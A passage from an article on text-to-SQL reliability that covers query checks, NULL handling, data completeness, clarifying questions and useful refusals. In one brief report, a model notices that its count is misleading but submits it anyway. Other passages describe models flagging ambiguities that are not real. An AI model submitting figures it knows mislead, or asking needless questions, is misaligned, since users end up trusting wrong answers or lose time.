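The reviewers also had to name the errors. GPT-4o identified 83% of reversed sort orders and 67% of missing conditions that the question had stated. It identified only 14% of missing conditions that the question implied, such as excluding NULLs, and 7% of errors in removing duplicates. Many silent choices involve implied conditions or duplicates, so a reviewer may overlook the same choice as the model that wrote the query.

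### Translating the query back and testing it on invented data

Alrashed and colleagues compared a direct review with two more elaborate checks. In a round-trip check, a model that hasn't seen the question translates the SQL into plain language, and another call compares the translation with the original question. The false margin query would be translated as something like "What share of total revenue does each region have?", which makes the substitution obvious.

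The other check works like a software test. A model invents a few rows of data and the answer the question should have for those rows. The system then runs the query on them and rejects the query if its result differs from that answer. The invented rows can include duplicates and NULLs that expose a faulty calculation.

Using Gemini 2.5 Pro on queries for Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark, the checks had these error rates:

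| Check | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct review | 77.5% | 6.2% |
| Round trip | 65.8% | 15.8% |
| Invented data | 59.5% | 16.9% |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% |

Direct review caught far fewer errors here than in *NL2SQL-BUGs*. The models and prompts differ, and the wrong queries here came from a stronger system, so their errors were probably subtler. Some queries counted as wrong were also correct. The researchers estimate from a hand-checked sample of rejected reference queries that the invented-data check actually accepts about 41% of wrong queries and rejects about 4% of correct ones.

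Showing an answer only when all three checks accepted it raised the accuracy of the displayed answers from 73.0% to 83.1%, but the system answered only 59% of the questions. Judged by the benchmarks' labels, it withheld about 24 correct answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions, so the checks are worthwhile if showing a wrong answer does more than 1.4 times as much harm as withholding a correct one. The round-trip and invented-data checks together take over 90 seconds, which is a long wait for a single figure such as revenue.

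Neither check reliably detects ambiguity. If the reviewing model also counts pending orders as revenue, the expected answer it generates will include them, and the query will pass.

### The cost of running a doubtful query

Running a query to judge it can take a lot of computation. A missing join condition may produce billions of rows, and measuring agreement means running up to ten queries instead of one. Entezari Maleki and colleagues found that agreement between the queries' results was the most reliable of the signals that don't need token probabilities, but they warn that it may not suit large company databases. They also tested versions that need less computation, which compare the text of the queries or the columns they use.

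A model could also write a command that deletes or changes records. The usual safeguard is read-only access, which prevents this. But a read-only query can still slow down a shared database or run up a large cloud bill, so the system also needs limits on how long a query may run and how much data it may scan. Read-only access also doesn't keep the results private. To get the model's confidence, one of Entezari Maleki and colleagues' methods puts up to 1,000 rows of results into the prompt, and a company may not want to send those rows to an outside provider.

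Richardson's reviewers avoided these problems because they judged each query without running it, and they still outperformed checking whether query results agree. Testing doubtful queries on invented data also avoids running them on the live database. But neither method uses the stored rows, so neither would reveal that the company's records start in 2019.

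## When the columns exist but the data do not

A question about revenue in 2015 passes any check of the schema because `orders` has amount and date columns, but the table has no rows from before January 2019. Models seem to detect this kind of gap less often than a missing column. When Shi and colleagues removed information from spreadsheets, models refused to answer more often when a whole field was missing than when only the necessary values were missing.

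### What SQL assumes about missing rows

A SQL query treats anything absent from the tables as if it did not exist. This is the closed-world assumption. It suits a complete staff list, where a missing name means that the person doesn't work there. Under the opposite, open-world assumption, a missing row proves nothing. The sales database needs the open-world assumption for the years before 2019, but SQL has no way to switch to it:

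| Question | What SQL returns | What may be true |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2015 | NULL | The company earned millions |
| Number of orders in 2015 | 0 | There were thousands |
| Customer 17's first order | January 14, 2019 | The customer had been buying for years |
| Revenue over the last ten years | The total for less than eight years | The real total is higher |

The first two results may at least make the manager suspicious, but the last two look normal, and a test for empty results would miss them.

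AI agents make the same mistake with partly stored data. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated food delivery company's data. One task asked how many location reports the couriers' app had sent in January. The app sends a report at every step of a job and every half hour while a courier is idle, but the database keeps only the hourly ones among the idle reports. Of 47 runs, 29 returned 13,575,751, the number of stored reports. The right answer was 14,541,453, about 7% higher.

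### NULL in totals and comparisons

A row can also be missing a value. SUM returns $5,600 for the four sample orders, but it skips the South order, whose price is NULL because the two sides haven't agreed on it. Elsewhere, a NULL price might mean that someone forgot to enter it or that the order was a free replacement. *Time to Move on* (2026) cites a survey of database practitioners that identified 23 uses of NULL, and argues that one marker cannot represent every type of missing information.

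NULL also affects conditions. In SQL, comparing anything with NULL gives a third truth value, "unknown", instead of true or false, and a WHERE clause keeps only the rows for which the condition is true. *Coping with Incomplete Data* (Console, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three book orders and two payments. John paid for order 1. Mary's payment has NULL as its order number.

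- **Which orders are unpaid?** SQL checks that each order number differs from 1 and from NULL. For orders 2 and 3, the second comparison is unknown, so SQL drops both and returns nothing. It looks as if customers have paid for everything, although two payments can't cover three separate orders.
- **Which customers have no paid order?** Mary's payment matches no order, so SQL lists Mary, who may well have paid for order 2.

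Both queries are natural ways to write the question, and both run without an error.

### Three meanings of an empty result

An empty result can mean that there was nothing to record, that nobody recorded the data, or that the query has a wrong filter. Repair stages are usually designed on the assumption that the filter is wrong. *MCI-SQL* (2026), for example, has the model check whether a search for school number "40" should use "0040" to match the stored value.

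This assumption is often right on the older benchmark WikiSQL, as it is on BIRD. *LLMSQL* (2025), a repaired version of WikiSQL, found that 49.25% of the original queries returned nothing, mostly because of differences in capitalization. But *Memo-SQL* (2026) criticizes the system Alpha-SQL for discarding every candidate query that returns an empty result. A search for customers who spent more than 1,000 on electronics can correctly find nobody if the shop has just opened.

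*SDE-SQL* (2025) describes a better way to investigate an empty result, which is to break the query into smaller probe queries and show the model which of them return rows. For completed orders in the North in 2015, the probes would find completed orders and orders in the North, but none from 2015. The system uses these results to revise the SQL. Revision can't help here, but the system could instead tell the manager that the database has no orders from 2015.

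### Correcting a false presupposition

A program from the 1970s did that. Kaplan's *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (1982) presents the program, CO-OP, which answered database questions in English. An earlier paper on the program, Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, illustrates the problem with a university course, CIS500. A user asks which students failed the course in spring 1977 and gets the reply "Nil". The user then asks whether anyone failed ("No") and how many people passed ("Zero"). The user learns that the university did not offer the course that spring only after asking a fourth question. The first three replies are true, but they don't correct the user's assumption that the course was offered.

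Kaplan calls the user's mistaken belief a presumption, a statement that follows from every direct answer to the question except one. If any student failed CIS500, the course took place. Only the answer "none" could be true if there was no course. Someone who knew there was no course would already know the answer and have no reason to ask, so asking the question shows that the user believes the course took place, and a plain "none" seems to confirm that belief.

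CO-OP finds false presumptions in four steps:

1. It represents the question as a network of sets. "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" contains students, Fs, courses and Linguistics, with links between them.
2. It runs the full query, and shows the result if there is one.
3. If the result is empty, it runs each connected part of the network as a separate query, such as "Linguistics courses" or "students that got Fs".
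4. It reports the smallest part that is empty, for example "I don't know of any linguistics courses."

The extra queries add no work when the first query succeeds, and the method needs no special knowledge of the subject. Kaplan ran it on a working database of research projects at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. In response to a question about who sponsored active projects in mass storage, the system reported no known projects in mass storage.

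For the manager's question, the reply would be "I don't know of any orders in 2015." This is much better than "$0" because it leaves open whether the company had no orders or the database has no records of them. The method can't determine which is true. It also has to treat the single NULL that SUM returns as an empty result, and it would never check the ten-year total, because that total isn't empty.

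### Certain answers

Some conclusions hold however the gaps might be filled. Imieliński and Lipski, in *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases* (1984), treat a table with missing values as a set of possible complete tables, one for each way of filling in the blanks. A certain answer is one that is correct in all of them. They give this example:

| Supplier | Location | Product | Quantity |
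|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | London | Nails | NULL |
| Brown | NULL | Bolts | NULL |
| Jones | NULL | Nuts | 40,000 |

If someone asks who supplies more than 10,000 items, Jones is a certain answer, while Smith and Brown are only possible ones. Imieliński and Lipski require a system to be safe, so that users cannot derive false conclusions, and complete, so that they can derive every valid one.

For a total, the certain answer is a range. If the company only takes orders between $0 and $10,000, the total for all four sample orders is between $5,600 and $15,600. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, applies the same reasoning to AI agents that receive only part of a result. In one example, an agent gets the first 100 of 343 accounts, and 12 of those 100 meet a further condition. Any number of the other 243 might also meet it, so the agent can be certain only that the count is between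 12 and 255.

When whole rows may be missing and nobody knows how many, the range of possible answers can become useless. We can then be certain only that revenue in 2015 was at least zero.

SQL doesn't compute certain answers. According to Console and colleagues, computing them for arbitrary queries would probably take impractically long on large databases, whereas ordinary SQL is fast. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) notes that SQL's results can omit certain answers and include uncertain ones. SQL includes an uncertain answer when it lists Mary among the customers with no paid order. To show how SQL can omit a certain answer, Console and colleagues ask which customers made a payment whose order number either is or isn't 2. Both customers qualify, whatever the missing number is, but SQL returns only John.

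### Stating which rows are complete

People at a company usually know more about the gaps in its data than the tables show. The sales team may know, for example, that the database has every order since January 2019. In 1989, Amihai Motro proposed recording such knowledge as statements about parts of a database. Alon Levy developed the idea in 1996, and Simon Razniewski and Werner Nutt later studied how to use such statements to determine whether a query's answer is complete.

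Razniewski's thesis, *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014), compares the available database, *Dᵃ*, with an ideal one, *Dⁱ*, that has no gaps. A query *Q* is complete if both give the same answer:

*Q*(*Dᵃ*) = *Q*(*Dⁱ*)

Nobody has the ideal database, so the equality has to be inferred from statements about the tables. *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries* (2024) gives an example about schools in the Italian district of Merano. The statements in the example guarantee that the database contains all the district's primary schools and all their pupils, so a list of those pupils is complete. A list of pupils who are learning a language may be incomplete, because records for languages other than English could be missing.

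One statement about the sales database is enough to settle most of the manager's questions: "`orders` contains every order dated January 1, 2019 or later." A program checks whether this statement covers every order that could count toward the answer. The statement covers all orders from 2025 and none from 2015. For the last ten years, it covers only the orders since 2019, so the system can give their total as a minimum, provided that amounts can't be negative. Revenue by industry also requires a statement about `customers`, because the join silently drops any order whose customer is missing from that table.

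A table can include every order and still lack values needed for a complete total. The South order is in the table, as stated, but its price is missing.

The approach is vulnerable because people have to write these statements and keep them true. If last night's import failed, the statement that the database contains every order since 2019 is false, and the program will wrongly certify this week's revenue. Zhang points out that such reasoning can certify only claims about the database, not about the world.

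### AskWise and the missing $50

Missing data can also hide an ambiguity. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives the example of three completed orders worth $60, $10 and $30 and a pending order with no amount. Total revenue is $100 whether or not pending orders count, because SUM skips the missing amount. A system that merges interpretations with identical results, such as Decide-Then-Answer, would show $100 and discard the choice between the two interpretations. But if the missing amount turns out to be $50, total revenue is $150 with pending orders and $100 without them.

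AskWise pairs each interpretation with each possible repair of the data, here a missing amount of either $0 or $50:

| Interpretation | Missing amount is $0 | Missing amount is $50 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | $100 | $150 |
| Completed orders only | $100 | $100 |

Each pair is called a world. The system runs queries in these worlds one at a time and follows two rules:

- It may ask about a choice only if it has found two remaining worlds that differ in that choice alone and give different results. The two results in the right-hand column show that the interpretation matters if the amount is $50. Comparing $150 with the $100 at bottom left would prove less, because both the interpretation and the amount differ.
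- It answers once it has run every remaining world and all of them give the same result, even if some choices are still open.

Suppose the system first totals all orders under both repairs and gets $100 and $150. The totals differ only because of the missing amount, so the system asks for it. If the user replies "$0", one more query shows that both interpretations give $100, and the system answers without asking about pending orders. If the user replies "$50", the system runs the query for completed orders, gets $100 instead of $150, and asks which total the user wants. The system could also ask about pending orders first, so that a user who wants only completed orders would never have to look up the missing amount.

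### Testing AskWise on changed data

Liang and colleagues tested how often two queries that differ in meaning happen to return identical results. They used AmbiQT, the benchmark in which each question has two valid queries, and ran both queries before and after swapping two values in one column. In 424 of 1,206 cases (35%), the queries agreed before the swap and disagreed after it. For example, a request for song names could be answered from either a column of tracks or a column of compositions. The two columns held the same list until the researchers swapped two compositions.

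The share of fragile agreements in a company database could differ from 35%, because AmbiQT's columns are often deliberate copies of each other and real corrections are not random swaps. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the real frequency would require data on actual repairs.

They tested the rules for asking on 120 artificial sales tasks. Each task had one choice of interpretation and three decisions about duplicate records, which makes 16 worlds. Each world took a turn as the true one, for a total of 1,920 episodes:

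| Policy | Queries run | Questions asked | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the first result | 1 | 0 | 580 |
| Ask about everything | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Run all worlds, then ask | 16 | 0.81 | 0 |
| AskWise, choosing the most useful question | 13.80 | 0.81 | 0 |
| AskWise, asking as soon as a choice matters | 13.18 | 0.84 | 0 |

The numbers of queries and questions are averages per episode. Trusting the first result gave a wrong answer 30% of the time. Asking about everything avoided these errors, but 79% of the questions concerned choices that could not affect the answer. Compared with asking about everything, the last policy asks roughly three fewer questions and runs about 12 more queries, so it is the better choice if one question is a greater burden than roughly four queries. That is likely when the manager is busy and the table is small, but less likely when each query scans billions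 of rows.

The 30% probably understates the danger, because these tasks had yes-or-no answers, such as whether there were at least six customers, and a wrong count can still lead to the right answer. On 300 similar tasks that required the full result, answers given without clarification were right only 38% of the time.

### When the list of worlds is incomplete

AskWise made no errors in these tests because the true world was always on its list and the simulated user always answered truthfully. The guarantee depends on both conditions.

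Language models don't reliably supply every interpretation of a question, and AskWise can't ask about one that isn't on its list. In a test on 155 AmbiQT questions, two models proposed up to four queries each, and their proposals missed about 30% of the reference results.

The list of repairs has the same problem. Testing $0 and $50 is enough to show that the pending order matters, but if its real value is $75, neither column contains the right total for all orders. The problem is worse when a whole year is missing. If the manager asks for 2015 revenue and the list contains only corrections to the amounts and statuses of stored orders, every interpretation returns NULL under every repair. All worlds then agree, so AskWise is allowed to return the blank as its final answer. To avoid this, it would need a world in which the 2015 orders exist but are not in the database, and no one could list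 all the amounts those orders might have.

A false reply rules out the true world, and the remaining worlds may then all lead to the same wrong answer. Users may also have no true reply to give, for example because nobody knows the price of the South order yet. In that case, a useful answer would give the total and mention that one order has no price yet.

### Checking dates, freshness, row counts and missing values

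A simple query can reveal many of these gaps before the system shows a figure:

```sql
SELECT MIN(order_date), MAX(order_date),
       COUNT(*), COUNT(*) - COUNT(amount)
FROM orders;
```

On the four sample rows, it returns January 14, 2019, September 22, 2026, four orders and one missing amount.

**Date coverage.** If the requested period starts before the earliest date in the data, the answer may be incomplete. Checking for this would flag both the 2015 question and the ten-year total. But the check can't determine whether the company started selling in 2019 or only started keeping these records then. In the first case, zero is the right answer for 2015, so someone who knows the company's history has to write the completeness statement. The check also misses gaps in the middle of the records.

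**Freshness.** If the latest order in the table were from September 22, the last eight days of the quarter might be missing. The time of the last successful import is better evidence, because the gap could also be a quiet week. Zhang warns that a correction can also make a saved answer wrong without changing any row in it. For example, a saved report that no September order exceeded $50,000 contains no rows, but one late entry can make it false. Zhang therefore proposes recording everything an answer depends on and marking the answer as possibly out of date when any of it changes.

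Row counts, such as orders per month or region, can reveal a failed import, and gaps in a sequence of record numbers can reveal deleted rows. The only run that passed the location-report task in *Argo-Bench*, by Claude Sonnet 5.5, used such gaps. The model noticed that the idle reports were stored only on the hour, estimated the missing ones from gaps in the report numbers, and compared the result with a second estimate. Reconstruction is risky, though. Claude Opus 5.5 also tried to reconstruct the number of reports, using 86 SQL queries and 32 Python calls, but it counted the wrong events and its answer was 48.7% too high.

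**Missing values.** The share of NULLs should be measured in the rows the query uses, because a column that is 99% full overall may be empty for one region. Models don't reliably check this. Shi and colleagues examined cases where models answered even though the data could not support an answer, and traced 18.4% of those cases to a failure to check whether the necessary values were there. Prompts that warned models about such problems helped, but the models still rarely refused to answer.

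These results support running the checks in ordinary code, but they don't show how many wrong answers the checks would prevent in a company. The checks must also affect the reply. In the location-report task, GPT-6 Astra detected the mismatch and wrote that its count didn't show how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway. Zhang argues that each recorded condition needs a program that acts on it. For the sales database, that program would withhold the figure for 2015 and label the ten-year total "since January 2019".

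## Asking for clarification and explaining a refusal

Withholding a misleading figure still leaves the manager without an answer. If the manager can supply the missing information, such as whether to count pending orders, the system should ask for it. Otherwise, as with the margin question, the system should explain why it can't give a figure.

A system that can ask for clarification has to decide whether to ask, what to ask, and which query the user's reply supports. Whether to ask depends on whether the expected benefit outweighs the disruption to the user. A system can do well at one of these decisions and badly at another. AmbiSQL, for example, was much better at detecting ambiguity than at finding the columns to ask about.

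### Choosing the most informative question

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, choose the question that should remove the most uncertainty about the right query. A language model writes several candidate queries and gives each a probability. A program then compares the candidates piece by piece, and every difference between them, such as a column or a condition, becomes a possible question. For a question *X* and a set of candidates *Y*, the expected information gain is

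gain(*X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

*H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the candidates before the user replies. The second term is the average entropy after the reply, with each possible reply weighted by its probability.

Suppose the sales company's financial year ends in October, and the model writes four candidates for "revenue last quarter":

| Query | Orders counted | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
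| A | All | July to September | 0.4 |
| B | Completed only | July to September | 0.3 |
| C | Completed only | August to October | 0.2 |
| D | Completed only | Last 90 days | 0.1 |

The entropy of these four is 1.85 bits. The system could ask either of two yes-or-no questions:

- **"Should pending orders count?"** There is a 40% chance of a yes, which leaves only A and no uncertainty. After a no, B, C and D remain, with an entropy of 1.46 bits. On average 0.6 × 1.46 = 0.88 bits remain, so the gain is 0.97 bits.
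- **"Do you mean July to September?"** This separates A and B from C and D. Either reply leaves two candidates, and on average 0.97 bits remain, so the gain is 0.88 bits.

The system should therefore ask about pending orders first. A yes-or-no question yields the most information, 1 bit, when both replies are equally likely. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a question with an 80% chance of one reply yields only 0.72 bits. A menu can yield more than 1 bit. One listing all three periods would yield 1.16 bits, more than either of the other questions.

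When the manager replies "completed only", the system removes A and divides the other probabilities by their total, 0.6, so that B rises to 0.5. It keeps asking questions until one candidate passes a confidence threshold or the remaining candidates no longer differ.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method with simulated replies on 290 Spider questions for which every candidate had a probability below 0.7. The final query was correct for 76.6% of them, compared with 73.4% when the system treated all replies as equally likely (a difference of about nine questions) and 70.1% when it picked its clarifying questions at random. Low probabilities also don't reliably indicate ambiguity, since a model can be unsure how to write a join even when the request is clear, and a user can't help much with that.

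One weakness of information gain as a guide is that it ignores how serious a mistake would be. In Qiu and colleagues' example, one choice is whether a list of employees should show every column or only names and numbers. A question about this could gain as many bits as a question about pending orders, even though the answer about pending orders changes the manager's figure by $600,000.

The other weakness is that two queries with different text may return the same result, so asking the user to choose between them wastes time. *PLEASQLARIFY* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) therefore groups candidates with similar results before calculating the gain. On AMBROSIA's questions, this often left only one meaning after three to five replies, while simpler methods could take many more. AskWise goes further and asks about a choice only after finding a case where that choice changes the result.

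### When the right query is not among the candidates

All of this assumes that one of the candidates is right. Suppose the manager reports to a parent company whose last quarter ran from June to August, and wants completed orders for that period. None of the four candidates covers it. The manager says that pending orders don't count, which removes A. The system asks about July to September and then August to October, and the manager says no both times. Only D, the last 90 days, is left, so its probability rises from 0.1 to 1, even though the manager never mentioned that period.

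The mistake comes from dividing by the total, which makes the probabilities of the remaining candidates add up to 1 even if they were all unlikely at the start. Every candidate for "profit margin by region" is wrong from the beginning, so if the system asked whether to include pending orders, the manager's truthful reply might only help it choose between two tables of revenue shares.

This also happened to real users in a study by Chan and colleagues, who had GPT-4o write about 50 candidate queries for each question and kept that set fixed. Seven of the 12 participants failed at least once to find the query they had in mind. When the researchers prompted them to consider alternatives, they settled on a different query they found acceptable. A manager working alone might do the same without noticing that the definition had changed.

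Generating 50 new candidates after every reply would help, but Chan and colleagues calculate that one request could then need up to 400 model calls. Adding a "none of these" option and generating more candidates only when the user picks it would take fewer calls. A system could also reserve some probability for the possibility that every candidate is wrong. A series of unexpected replies would then increase that probability, and the system could write new candidates or refuse instead of settling on D, as the method above would.

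### Open questions, menus and visual choices

The same choice can reach the user as an open question, a menu or a picture. *ARCS* compares several of these forms on 311 tasks over six large databases, which its makers left unmodified. They spent about 2.5 hours annotating each question, because realistic requests are often unclear in several places at once. "Report the total revenue for each nation in 1995" leaves four points open:

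- revenue before or after discounts
- returned items included or excluded
- the customer's nation or the supplier's
- which of four dates has to fall in 1995

A list of complete interpretations, as in Decide-Then-Answer, would need 32 entries, but four separate menus need only ten options in total. The interface in *ARCS* handles a phrase with no fixed set of meanings, such as "high transaction amount", by offering a slider for the threshold and a choice of whether to include values equal to it.

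The comparison used OpenAI's model o4-mini and a simulated user:

| Form of asking | Correct final queries | User effort |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, at most one | 31.5% | 20 |
| Open questions, at most three | 39.6% | 27 |
| Open questions, no limit | 43.7% | 34 |
| List of complete interpretations | 28.9% | 39 |
| Menus and sliders | 42.4% | 18 |

Menus and sliders were about as accurate as unlimited open questions for roughly half the effort. But the effort score assumes that reading a token takes a tenth as much effort as writing one, which favors any interface that replaces writing with reading. Someone who doesn't know the difference between a shipping date and a receipt date may need longer to choose from a menu than the score suggests.

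A small user study had a similar result. Eight people who regularly analyze tables used a conversational interface and one with menus, and rated each from 1 to 7. On average, they rated conversation as taking more effort (3.50 versus 2.63 for menus) and causing more frustration (2.88 versus 2.00), but their confidence in the result was nearly the same (5.25 versus 5.38). With eight participants, differences of less than one point are only suggestive, and the ratings don't show which interface led to more correct answers.

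A menu also makes the user's reply easier for the system to use. Each option corresponds to one condition that the system can insert into the query, while a typed reply such as "the usual way" needs interpreting and may itself be ambiguous. An open question is still necessary when the system can't list the likely answers.

The visual interface in *PLEASQLARIFY* shows the candidate queries as small shapes on a map, placing those with similar results close together. Users can answer yes-or-no questions about parts of the SQL, select an area of the map or pick individual clauses. The 12 study participants were computer science students and professionals who knew some SQL, and each worked on up to five questions from AMBROSIA. They completed 84.4% of the subtasks, counting partial solutions.

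The map's main benefit was to show people choices they had overlooked. Four participants said they hadn't realized a question was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. One of them noticed that films "lasting 2 hours" could mean exactly two hours or longer. Five found a query they considered more useful than the one they had wanted. An open question such as "What do you mean by revenue?" doesn't show people the alternatives.

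The map suits analysts better than managers because its questions are about SQL clauses. The test tables had fewer than ten rows. Chan and colleagues describe the map as a research tool and suggest turning parts of it into smaller components for ordinary chat interfaces.

### Training a model to ask

Most of these systems prompt an existing model. *Learning to Clarify*, from 2024, instead trained a small model, Zephyr 7B, to choose between asking and answering. Each training example pairs a response that takes the right action with one that takes the wrong action, for example a guessed query where the model should have asked. During training, the model also writes its own response:

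1. A classifier determines whether the response asks or answers. If this is the wrong action, the response becomes the losing example in the pair.
2. If the action is right, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer.
3. If the final answer is good enough, the whole conversation becomes the winning example. Otherwise it becomes the losing one.

The second step matters because a clarifying question is useful only if it leads to a better answer. The model then learns from each pair through direct preference optimization, which minimizes

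loss = −log σ(β log [π(*w*) / π₀(*w*)] − β log [π(*l*) / π₀(*l*)])

Here π(*w*) and π(*l*) are the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to the winning and losing responses, π₀ is the model before training, and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls as the winning response becomes more likely and the losing one less likely, relative to the original model. The constant β controls how strongly the comparison counts.

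The table shows the results on AmbigSQL, which pairs clear and ambiguous requests, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations:

| Training conversations | Method | Right choice to ask or answer | Correct final query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.4% | 21.9% |
| 50 | Preference training | 80.8% | 43.6% |
| 250 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.8% | 51.0% |
| 250 | Preference training | 99.9% | 52.3% |

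The new method helped most when data was scarce. With 250 conversations, both methods chose almost perfectly between asking and answering. This result is suspicious because, as with other edited benchmarks, the model may have learned to recognize the editing. Despite its near-perfect choices, about half of the model's final SQL queries were wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with ten examples, made the right choice only 79.4% of the time but got 70.3% of the final queries right.

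*Learning to Clarify* warns that noisy training labels can teach a model to ask unnecessary questions. This happens when the labels mark requests as needing clarification even though most people would consider them clear.

Later work on reinforcement learning, such as that of Tsvilodub and colleagues, has focused more on abstaining than on asking. Rewarding a model for asking would also require a penalty for each question, which may be hard to set. A badly chosen penalty could teach the model to ask about everything or nothing, much as the penalties in *Honesty Is a Race* led to all-or-nothing abstention.

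### BIRD-INTERACT

Many tests of clarification use short conversations about a single unclear point, but *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses longer ones. The full version has 600 tasks, of which 410 are analytical questions and 190 involve managing a database, such as changing records or creating tables. Twelve expert annotators started with clear tasks, then made the request vague, for instance by writing "elderly people" without an age, or deleted definitions from the accompanying documents. In one task, "urgent care" depends on a score called AVS, which depends on two other measures. Without the definition of AVS, the model can't connect the request to the data and has to ask.

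Each task has about four such gaps on average. Once the model solves the first part, the simulated user makes a follow-up request, which may depend on changes the first part made to the database.

Models face these tasks in two modes. In the conversational mode, the model asks its questions, submits a query and gets one chance to correct it. It may ask one question per gap plus three more, so a task with four gaps allows seven. In the agent mode, the model decides when to look up documents, explore the database, ask the user or submit a query. Each action uses part of a budget, and asking and submitting use the most.

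| Model | Conversation: first part | Conversation: both parts | Agent: first part | Agent: both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 8.7% | 29.2% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 14.2% | 27.8% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 10.3% |

These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the pattern of failures is more informative. GPT-5 was the best of seven models in the agent mode and the worst in the conversational mode. To find out why, Huo and colleagues gave it the clarification conversations from two models that had done better, Qwen3-Coder and o3-mini, and had it write only the SQL. Its success rate rose markedly. GPT-5 could write the queries once it had the right information, but it was bad at getting that information from the user.

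A newer model shows the same split between writing queries and finding ambiguities. In *ARCS*, GPT-6 Sol wrote a correct query for 74.6% of the tasks when it received the intended interpretation, compared with 67.5% for GPT-5. But it found every ambiguity in only 40.8% of the tasks, compared with 59.2% for GPT-5. When the models had to handle the whole task themselves, GPT-6 Sol's better SQL did not make up for the ambiguities it missed, and it got 51.8% of the tasks right, compared with 57.9% for GPT-5.

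### How a simulated user differs from a person

Benchmarks like these need thousands of replies, so a language model plays the user. Its prompt has to include the intended meaning of the question, and the model may reveal more of that meaning than the system asked for. Suppose the system asks a simulated manager which quarter they mean, and the reply is "July to September, completed orders only". The system then correctly excludes pending orders without having noticed that the original question was unclear about them, so its score is too high.

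Huo and colleagues used 2,100 test questions to measure how well simulated users avoid such leaks. Ordinary simulated users failed to turn down as many as 67.4% of the improper questions, such as requests for the reference answer. The researchers therefore split the task between two model calls. The first decides whether the question concerns a known gap, concerns another part of the reference query, or is improper. The second writes the reply, using only the information that the first permits. This reduced the failure rate to as little as 2.7%. *ARCS* adopted a similar design after a simpler simulated user gave away details that nobody had asked about.

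Huo and colleagues also had human experts play the user in 100 tasks with seven models. The models' success rates with the experts correlated at 0.84 with their success rates with the new simulated user, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary simulated user. This is encouraging evidence that tests with the new simulated user rank models much as tests with people would, although seven models is a small sample. It doesn't show that people would put up with the same number of questions.

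A simulated user will probably answer far more questions than a manager would. It processes each one in full and keeps replying until it reaches a fixed limit, even if the questions are pointless, whereas a person might give up after one silly question. It also has an exact goal that never changes. Five of Chan and colleagues' participants found something better than their original query, but a benchmark with one hidden target would mark that outcome as an error.

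### Do frequent questions drive users away?

People who use an AI system to avoid talking to an analyst may resent its questions, though questions aren't unusual in this kind of work. Chan and colleagues point to CoSQL, a collection of 2,459 conversations in which people asked SQL experts for data. In 31.9% of them, at least one request needed clarification. A system that asked roughly a third of its users for clarification would be behaving much like a human expert, if it asked about the right things.

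Current models often list ambiguities that aren't real. In *ARCS*, GPT-5 at its default setting found all the real ambiguities in 59.2% of the tasks, but it always listed something extra in those tasks, so its list was never exactly right. GPT-6 Sol's list was exactly right in 9.3% of the tasks. Some models questioned the meaning of "created pull requests", which the database defines clearly, or treated "year" as open-ended when there were tables for only two years. Others offered two options with the same meaning, such as the last quarter of 1996 plus all of 1997, and the continuous period from October 1996 to the end of 1997.

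The value of further questions also falls quickly. With open questions in *ARCS*, raising the limit from one question to three added 8 points of accuracy, and raising it from three to five added only 0.3. Removing the limit added 4 more. Participants in Chan and colleagues' study found the first choices relevant but described later ones as "less relevant" or "optional". One said the process felt like "validating more, rather than being in control".

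Neither user study could show whether clarifying questions drive people away, because the participants had agreed to finish a set of tasks. Chan and colleagues also paid theirs $25. Testing this objection would require records from a working product that show how often people ignore a question, abandon a request or stop using the tool. The objection is plausible, but it will remain untested until someone publishes such records.

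An AI system that needs clarification can ask only about the one or two choices that change the figure most, and show a provisional answer at the same time: "$4.8 million, including pending orders. Count completed orders only?" A manager who is happy with the first figure can ignore the question. This works when the system has a reasonable default, but if the figure is for a published report, it is safer to wait for the reply.

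### What a useful refusal contains

Some questions remain unanswerable even after the user clarifies them. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that an agent that stops should name the unmet condition and propose a next step: a specific question to the user, one limited check, or a handoff to a person that includes an account of what the agent tried. They write about agents that take actions, such as paying a bonus or deleting a database, but the same advice fits data questions. For "revenue in 2015," the agent should check the earliest date in the data, and for "profit margin by region," it should hand the question to someone who has the costs.

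For a data question, a useful refusal has five parts:

1. **The missing item, by name.** "No cost data" is something the manager can check or correct. "Insufficient data" isn't.
2. **What the data can support.** This tells the manager that the database is still useful and what it covers.
3. **The nearest question that has an answer.** It should keep as much of the original request as possible, here the revenue and the regions.
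4. **Any proxy, labeled as a proxy.** A proxy is a substitute that the system can calculate, such as each region's share of revenue. The label belongs in the column heading as well as the text, because people copy tables without the sentences around them.
5. **Who could supply the missing data.** The system should take this from a maintained record of who is responsible for which data. If it has no such record, it should leave this part out, because an invented contact wastes more time than none.

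A poor reply to the margin question would be:

> I'm sorry, but I can't answer that with the available data. Please rephrase your question.

No rephrasing will produce a cost column. The advice may even do harm, because the manager might keep trying until some version of the question yields a table. A good reply would be:

> I can't calculate profit margin by region because this database has no cost data. I can show you each region's revenue for any period since January 2019. I could also show each region's share of total revenue, but that isn't a profit margin and doesn't show which regions are profitable. The finance department keeps the cost figures. If it can provide them by region, the margins will be easy to calculate.

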